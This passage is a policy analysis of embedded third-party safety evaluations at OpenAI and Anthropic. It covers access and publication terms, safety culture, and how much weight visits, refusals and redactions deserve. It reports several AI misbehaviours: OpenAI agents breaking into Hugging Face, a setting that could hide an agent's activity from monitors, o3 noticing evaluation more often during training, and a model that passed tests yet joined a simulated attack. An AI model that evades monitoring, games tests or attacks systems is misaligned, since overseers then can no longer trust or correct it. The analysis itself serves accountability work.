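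NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

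Hospital staff could approach Keogh's reviewers in confidence, but OpenAI would find out if one of its engineers took a concern to Apollo. This is more of a deterrent because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers only weeks earlier, one of whom says he was dismissed over his dealings with METR.

Internal messages would also have been useful because, like the staff rosters of an ordinary month, they come from days when nobody was visiting. Staff wrote them without an assessor in mind, so they are better evidence of how people discuss a deadline than an interview about deadlines. They also contain personal matters and trade secrets, which is a reason to restrict a search but not necessarily to rule it out.

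Apollo faces a second restriction, on what it can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't use information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the earlier example, where a manager nominated the 15 interviewees, the visitors had a 26% chance of hearing about the hidden problem. If they could confirm only half of what they heard, the chance that readers would learn of it would fall to 13%.

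This rule does protect OpenAI from rumours and from employees' honest mistakes. Apollo may also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. One refusal might only reflect a lawyer's caution, but many could reasonably make readers suspicious. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

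OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements on things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims. This answers part of the criticism, since an assessor who wants to know whether a model deceives people may learn more from the model than from its developers. But it doesn't explain why someone who volunteers a concern should need the company's involvement first.

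Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version, including those results, so at least somebody other than the managers concerned will see them.

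Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and mentions a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier's satisfaction with its customer isn't an independent assessment.

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the pilot's scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

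OpenAI's announcement partly supports Meinke. OpenAI wrote that even the first stage of Apollo's work would include "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural. But the word "selected" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over which models to include, and the written agreement might settle the matter. The public knows about the disagreement only because Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. In METR's pilot earlier in the year, a company unhappy with the scope could have left without readers hearing of it.

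### Whether anyone examined safety culture

Hao's profile came closest to an assessment of culture, though she was a journalist and nobody had asked her to make one. None of the 2026 assessments had safety culture as its subject. METR examined whether agents could go rogue and how fast research was speeding up, and the visit after the Hugging Face attack concerned a single incident. The tasks in OpenAI's pilot are about models, training and monitoring. Apollo argues that a company's norms matter as much as its models, but the four claims it will examine are about whether models subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect it.

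A report that mentions no cultural problems is therefore only weak evidence that the company has none. Suppose a technical report would mention a serious cultural problem 5% of the time if there was one, and 2% of the time if there wasn't. A report that mentions none would then lower a reader's estimate of the chance of such a problem only from 30% to 29%. METR's interviews with 15 people at Anthropic don't change this much, because they were about the speed of research and not about what happens to people who object to a launch.

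The assessments produced some evidence about culture by accident. The difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report shows how the company phrased an uncomfortable estimate for the public, and that it let an outsider see the original. The miscounted survey answer in the February report might suggest carelessness in the company's favour, but it was only one answer.

A company's treatment of its evaluators is more informative in one respect, because they experience it themselves for weeks rather than relying on anyone's description. If OpenAI did narrow Apollo's task after announcing it, that shows how the company behaves when openness becomes inconvenient. But the change may reflect the attitudes of lawyers and security staff more than those of the engineers who decide whether a model is safe to train. A team assessing culture would have to find out which of these groups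 made the decision and whether anyone objected.

### Evaluators and departing staff

In the autumn of 2026, the evaluators' reports sounded much calmer than the statements of people who had left. METR called the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, while Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The two statements are compatible because METR was judging models that already existed, and Coxon was talking about systems that companies might build over several years. METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed makes Coxon's worry more pressing.

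That finding doesn't support his other claim, that racing against competitors leads companies to cut corners. A company can speed up its research and still test its models carefully. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and METR's question was about speed. The visitors and the departing employee both give outsiders very little direct evidence on this point.

The evaluators' personal opinions could also be stronger than their official reports. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. In its review, METR had said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Part of the difference may be that she was writing in November about newer models. But an individual,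 including someone who has just resigned, can also publish an impression without needing a team to agree on it and defend it line by line.

David Robinson complains that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, but the evaluators' assignments don't cover this. Apollo and Transluce could find in their pilots that OpenAI's tests work well without contradicting him. To test his account, an evaluator would have to examine several launches and look for safety objections that managers had overruled.

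Under Apollo's terms, even an evaluator who heard Robinson's opinion from ten current employees could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo established it from other evidence. Meeting either condition is possible for a specific fact, such as the date of a cancelled test, but much harder for a judgement that the culture is broken. For this reason alone, evaluators' reports on OpenAI will probably sound more favourable than former employees' accounts, even if everyone is honest.

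Evaluators and former insiders do agree about access. Transluce says the access falls short of an employee's, and Apollo says the terms don't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. The three dismissed researchers and the research leader who backed their recommendations also wanted OpenAI to keep its promise. The evaluators would benefit from more access, and the three researchers have a dispute with their former employer, but the research leader had neither motive.

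## How much weight AI evaluations should give to visits and interviews

Even evaluators with full access to a company would have to decide how much to rely on what they see and what staff tell them. Since September 2026, researchers and evaluators have proposed several ways of running such assessments. They disagree about whether evaluators should search freely for problems or test the company's specific claims.

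### Continuous access or specific claims

The most detailed proposal comes from GovAI, an AI policy research centre. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should have the same access to systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors. It calls for continuous access and a detailed public report at least every quarter, because AI companies change their models and safeguards too quickly for findings from an occasional visit to stay accurate.

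Charnock and colleagues want all three kinds of access because each reveals things the others miss. While working on Anthropic's live systems, METR's tester found that changing one setting could disguise an AI agent's activity so that the monitoring would probably miss it. Interviews would probably not have revealed this, because the company hadn't known about the weaknesses METR found. Staff can, however, describe gaps that nobody has written down, and evaluators who sit in on meetings can see whether managers follow the written process. Documents may show that the company tested a safeguard only against weak attacks. Employees may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

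For companies that can't yet offer continuous access, the GovAI paper compares four ways of timing a visit:

| Timing | When evaluators come | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | When the company agrees to a visit | It may agree only when it expects good news |
| Periodic | On a fixed schedule, such as every three months | It has time to prepare |
| Event-based | After an agreed trigger, such as a serious incident or a large rise in a model's abilities | Often only the company knows that the trigger has occurred |
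| Unannounced | At a random time within an agreed period | Vetting, equipment and supervision are hard to arrange without notice |

Charnock and colleagues think unannounced visits give more confidence that evaluators are seeing normal work. But such a visit might force a company to interrupt a large training run, and surprise adds little when evaluators examine something the company couldn't easily change beforehand.

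Unannounced checks are much less of a burden when the evaluators are already in the building. An evaluator who has been vetted and has a company laptop can ask on any day to see the previous night's alerts. Continuous access could include a small unannounced check every week, but it could also make evaluators too used to the place, as happened to the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse. The GovAI paper suggests that colleagues who don't work inside the company should periodically review the findings.

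In a letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum sets out minimum conditions for evaluations. The signatories want companies to admit several evaluation organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one-on-one, and to the board without going through management. The company would have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

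Some of the signatories run organizations that would do this work, so they would benefit from the conditions they propose. The conditions still address past failures, such as the lack of private conversations at Theresienstadt and the Gujarat auditors' dependence on their clients.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the safety claims of the company being evaluated, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify one by one. In Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, one claim is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control. With a claim like this, both sides have to consider beforehand what would count as evidence against it, and the evaluation is less likely to end in a vague impression.

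Evaluators risk overlooking anything the company made no claim about. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, raised a similar objection to the company's programme. NPR quotes him as writing that embedded auditing needs employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Sydney Von Arx told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their own blind spots.

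Both are right about different problems. Testing claims works well for a problem that outsiders can name, but finding one that nobody has thought of requires time without a fixed assignment. Apollo's method could also make culture easier to assess if companies made claims that someone could disprove. An evaluator wouldn't know what to look for to test "We have a strong safety culture," but could disprove "Every written safety objection in the past year received a written answer before launch" by finding one objection that didn't.

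There is also a case for relying mainly on tests that a second team can repeat, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. However, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test, much as nurses wash their hands more often in front of an auditor. Charnock and colleagues report that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. They also describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus. The company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, but it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Even a perfect test of a model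 can't show whether managers would delay a launch because of the result.

Some people worry that outside assessments will reassure the public more than they should. The UK's AI Security Institute values independent evaluations as a check on companies' claims, but considers the science too young for them to certify that a system is safe. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who learn only that a review took place may take the company's participation as proof that its practices are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them. Its members would benefit if regulators left more to those processes, but visitors clearly can't do the daily work of keeping a company safe.

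The Karachi factory's certificate shows that it is reasonable to worry about false reassurance. But that worry isn't a reason to keep evaluators out, because readers can treat a clean visit as evidence against only the problems that evaluators had a fair chance of finding.

### What outsiders can grade without a visit

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on public material, such as research papers and the companies' reports on their models, and on the companies' own answers to a survey. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a grade from A to F in each area, deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute then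 averages their grades.

| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. That doesn't show that the other four are less safe, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer gives the experts less evidence to credit. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, so part of the grade reflects agreement with the institute's views. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't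 tell whether all seven roughly agreed or a few harsh graders pulled down the average.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI got the highest grade of any company for risk assessment, though it was only a C+. Nobody could have predicted that attack from published documents, which can show that a company has a plan for containing its agents but rarely show whether the plan works.

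The EU's code of practice addresses culture more directly and gives examples of what would indicate the "healthy risk culture" it calls for. In its examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about serious risks. Staff who assess those risks are independent enough to be unbiased. Anonymous surveys find that employees are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Employees also use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

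These are sensible things to look for, but under the code the company is largely responsible for checking them itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must decide who assesses its handling of the most serious risks, who can be its own auditors, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code calls for independent outsiders to evaluate models. They also mention an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. But a company could comply with every written requirement and still have staff who are afraid to object.

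### Four claims about a company

How much a visit should count depends on the claim being made about the company. The table below gives rough weights for four claims. The weights are judgements based on how each kind of evidence has performed in other industries, not measurements.

| Claim | Visit and interviews | Records | Technical tests | Anonymous surveys | Insider disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
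| A safety procedure exists | Little | Most | Some | Little | Little |
| Staff follow it | Some | Most | A lot for automated safeguards | Some | Some |
| Staff can object | A lot, if private | Some | None | A lot | A lot |
| Leaders protect safety under commercial pressure | Little, unless evaluators watch a decision | Most | Little | Some | A lot |

The existence of a procedure is the easiest claim to check and reveals the least about culture. Evaluators can usually confirm it by reading the procedure and checking its date, and a technical test can confirm that an automated monitor is switched on. Interviews and surveys can also show whether staff understand the procedure; poor understanding was a problem at Boeing. An insider matters here mainly if the document is fake or nobody has used it since a regulator asked for it.

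To find out whether staff follow a procedure, evaluators need records from days they choose themselves. If a company's policy is to review every serious alert within 24 hours, evaluators could pick three ordinary weeks and compare the time of each alert with the time someone opened it. Interviews can then help explain the exceptions. An engineer might say that the late alerts were all duplicates, which the evaluators can check, or that everyone ignores alerts in launch week, which would be much more serious. A survey can show how common such exceptions are, and an insider may know which week to pick.

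Evaluators can also test automated safeguards from start to finish by having an AI agent do something forbidden but harmless, then checking whether the monitor flags it, whether a person notices, and what that person does. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could tag the evaluators' activity so that false alarms don't disrupt real work. But if the staff who respond to alerts can see the tag, they will know it is a drill, and the test won't show how they behave on a normal day. Instead, one or two senior people could keep the list of tests.

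Conversations matter most for checking the claim that staff can object. No technical test can check this, and records contain only the objections that someone put in writing. Records are still worth reading because they show what happened next to the person who objected. Practice can also differ greatly from policy. For example, the Future of Life Institute considers the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

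An anonymous survey can reach people who would never talk to an evaluator, and it works best if the evaluators run it themselves. The nuclear industry's results suggest asking about events rather than principles. "In the past year, did you keep a safety concern to yourself?" should be more informative than "Do you feel responsible for safety?" Evaluators should also look beyond the average. If 4% of a company of 2,000 say they kept a serious concern to themselves, that is 80 people, and it matters a lot whether half of them work in the same department. However, evaluators can't publish results for a team of six without making its members easy to identify.

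Private interviews can reveal why people stayed silent. Former employees are especially useful to interview if no exit agreement restricts what they can say. A disclosure that someone lost their job for objecting deserves a thorough check, but the absence of such disclosures is only weak evidence of a good safety culture.

Claims about how leaders act under commercial pressure are the hardest to test, because the decisions that matter are few and made in private. Asking executives about their priorities reveals almost nothing, as the interviews in English hospitals showed. Evaluators can learn more by asking when a safety concern last delayed a launch, how long the delay lasted and who opposed it, and then reading the messages and minutes from that week. Delaying a product that wasn't ready anyway costs the company nothing, so it shows little about how leaders would act when safety is expensive.

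According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, in some cases citing what competitors might do. A visit in which executives sound sincere shouldn't outweigh this public record. But a weaker pledge could be more honest if the leaders had concluded that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. The internal discussion would help show whether they reached that conclusion on the evidence or because the pledge had become inconvenient.

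A visit reveals most about a company's safety culture if evaluators are in the room while managers decide on a launch. The managers know someone is watching, so one good meeting isn't enough evidence. Insiders who attended earlier meetings can say whether this one was typical. The dates of technical tests can show evaluators which period to ask about. For example, if a company's own tests found a serious fault on Monday and the model went on sale on Thursday, evaluators can ask what happened between those days.

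Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model to go out of date fastest and conclusions about governance slowest, because companies seldom change who has the authority to stop a release. They are right about formal authority, but people's willingness to use it could change within a week, for example after a colleague is dismissed.

### Two visits to the same company

The terms of a visit can matter more than its length. Suppose a reader again starts with a 30% estimate that a company has a serious hidden problem. In one kind of visit, the company chooses the interviewees, and the evaluators report a problem 20% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't. In the other, the evaluators choose whom to interview, talk to them in private and compare what they hear with records. They report a problem 70% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there isn't. These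 numbers are illustrative, but the first visit's low detection rate is in line with the earlier example of nominated interviewees.

| | Company chooses the interviewees | Evaluators choose, talk in private and read records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% |
| Estimate after a clean visit | 27% | 12.5% |
| Estimate after an adverse finding | 63% | 75% |

Bayes' rule gives the last two rows. A clean visit of the first kind should hardly change the reader's estimate, while one of the second kind should cut it by more than half. Adverse findings from the two kinds of visit differ much less in their effect, so readers should take a serious problem reported by people the company picked almost as seriously as one found on the better kind of visit.

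Repeated visits where the company chooses the interviewees are a poor substitute for one visit on better terms. It would take seven clean visits of this kind to reassure a reader as much as one clean visit on those better terms, and only if the seven were independent. Visits to the same company on the same terms rarely are, so quarterly reports based on them don't add up to strong evidence.

If evaluators visited 1,000 such companies, the second method would find 150 more of the 300 real problems, but it would wrongly accuse 70 companies instead of 35. Evaluators can reduce the harm to wrongly accused companies by publishing the specific facts behind each accusation along with the company's reply.

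### Terms that improve a visit

Several terms would move a visit from the first kind towards the second:

- The evaluators pick interviewees from a full list of staff, and can also contact contractors and people who have left.
- The company confirms in writing that nobody will suffer for talking to them, and releases former staff from any agreement that would stop them.
- Interviews take place without managers or lawyers, and the company doesn't learn who said what. Anyone may approach the evaluators without telling the company.
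- The evaluators choose which weeks of records to read, including the messages and minutes around particular decisions.
- They may report what several employees told them independently, without waiting for the company to confirm it.
- The company can request redactions only in narrow categories and by a deadline, and someone outside management reads the full version.
- The public learns when an assessment starts, so that a company can't abandon it unnoticed.
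- Neither the evaluators' income nor their next invitation depends on what they find.

Interviews work well only if evaluators both choose the interviewees and talk to them in private. Even the right engineer will say little if her manager is going to read a summary, and privacy won't help if the organization chose the interviewees because they know nothing.

The terms on publication matter as much as those on access, because readers can learn only what the evaluators are allowed to report. Suppose the better visit goes ahead, but the company can keep half of all adverse findings out of the report. The report then has a sensitivity of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a clean report lowers the reader's estimate only to 23%. Readers lose most of the benefit of better access, although the evaluators may have learned a great deal.

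Some of these terms would make an honest company uncomfortable too. An employee with a grudge could mislead evaluators. Requiring two independent accounts, or one account and a document, would be a fairer safeguard than letting the company decide what counts as confirmed. Private conversations could also reveal trade secrets. The GovAI paper offers safeguards against this, such as company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they may join a competitor.

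### What to make of refusals and redactions

When a company refuses a request, a clean result is less reassuring because the evaluators had less chance of finding problems. The refusal may itself be evidence of a problem, if companies with something to hide refuse more often than others. That evidence is weaker when a company could have many innocent reasons for refusing.

AI companies have many such reasons. Code and training methods are valuable to competitors, and details of security systems could help an attacker. Internal messages contain personal information about staff and confidential information about customers. Lawyers may also object because documents can become harder to keep out of court once outsiders have them. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. California is suing OpenAI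 over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's lawyers have reason to be cautious even if the messages are harmless. A request may also take too much staff time.

A company's refusal of a very broad request is therefore weak evidence of a serious problem. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a company has one, and they ask for unrestricted access to all internal messages. If 80% of companies with a serious problem would refuse, and 70% of those without one would too, a refusal raises the estimate only to 33%. The evaluators could instead ask only for messages about one launch, agree to read them on a company laptop and let someone remove personal details first. If 30% of companies with a problem would still refuse, but only 10% of the others, a refusal raises the estimate from 30% to 56%. Evaluators can therefore learn more from a refusal if they first address the objections that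 a company without a serious problem might have.

Asking every company for the same things also helps. If four companies let evaluators interview former staff and a fifth doesn't, the fifth can't easily claim that such interviews are impossible. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give evaluators a specific reason for each refusal. Evaluators could publish these reasons in general terms so that readers can see whether they stay consistent. If a company refuses on security grounds and then gives the same information to a friendly journalist, its explanation becomes less credible.

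A refusal of access should count mainly against the claim it concerns. If a company won't show how it trains its models, readers have less reason to believe what it says about training, but they have learned little about whether its staff can object. A refusal to allow private interviews is a more worrying sign about culture, since an hour of private conversation needn't expose any code. Even then, the reason may be innocent, such as a manager's fear that nervous junior staff will disclose secrets. The company could address this fear by briefing them on what is secret, without having anyone sit in.

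Redactions require similar judgement, but they are harder to assess because readers can't see what is missing. The terms that govern redaction matter more than the number of visible redactions. Charnock and colleagues write that in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact anything non-public except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. They also note that METR's report on four companies omitted some supporting context without marking each omission. A page with no visible redactions may therefore still be incomplete.

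What a company redacts from an evaluation report can suggest its motive. Protecting trade secrets is a plausible motive if the company removes the details of a method but leaves the evaluators' conclusion and their confidence in it. It is less plausible if the company removes only the unfavourable numbers from an experiment. Usually only the evaluators can tell which has happened, so they need the right to say whether the missing material supports their conclusions, weakens them or would change how a reader sees the company. Mowshowitz quotes terms that give Apollo a version of this right at OpenAI, allowing it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

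A company can also withdraw from an assessment. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let the company block the findings but still require the evaluators to disclose the purpose and dates of their work. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to take part, and it lets the public see a withdrawal and ask about it. The company might have left over a real dispute about security, and it could say so. But if it had seen a draft of the findings before it left, readers should treat its departure as closer to an adverse finding than to no finding.
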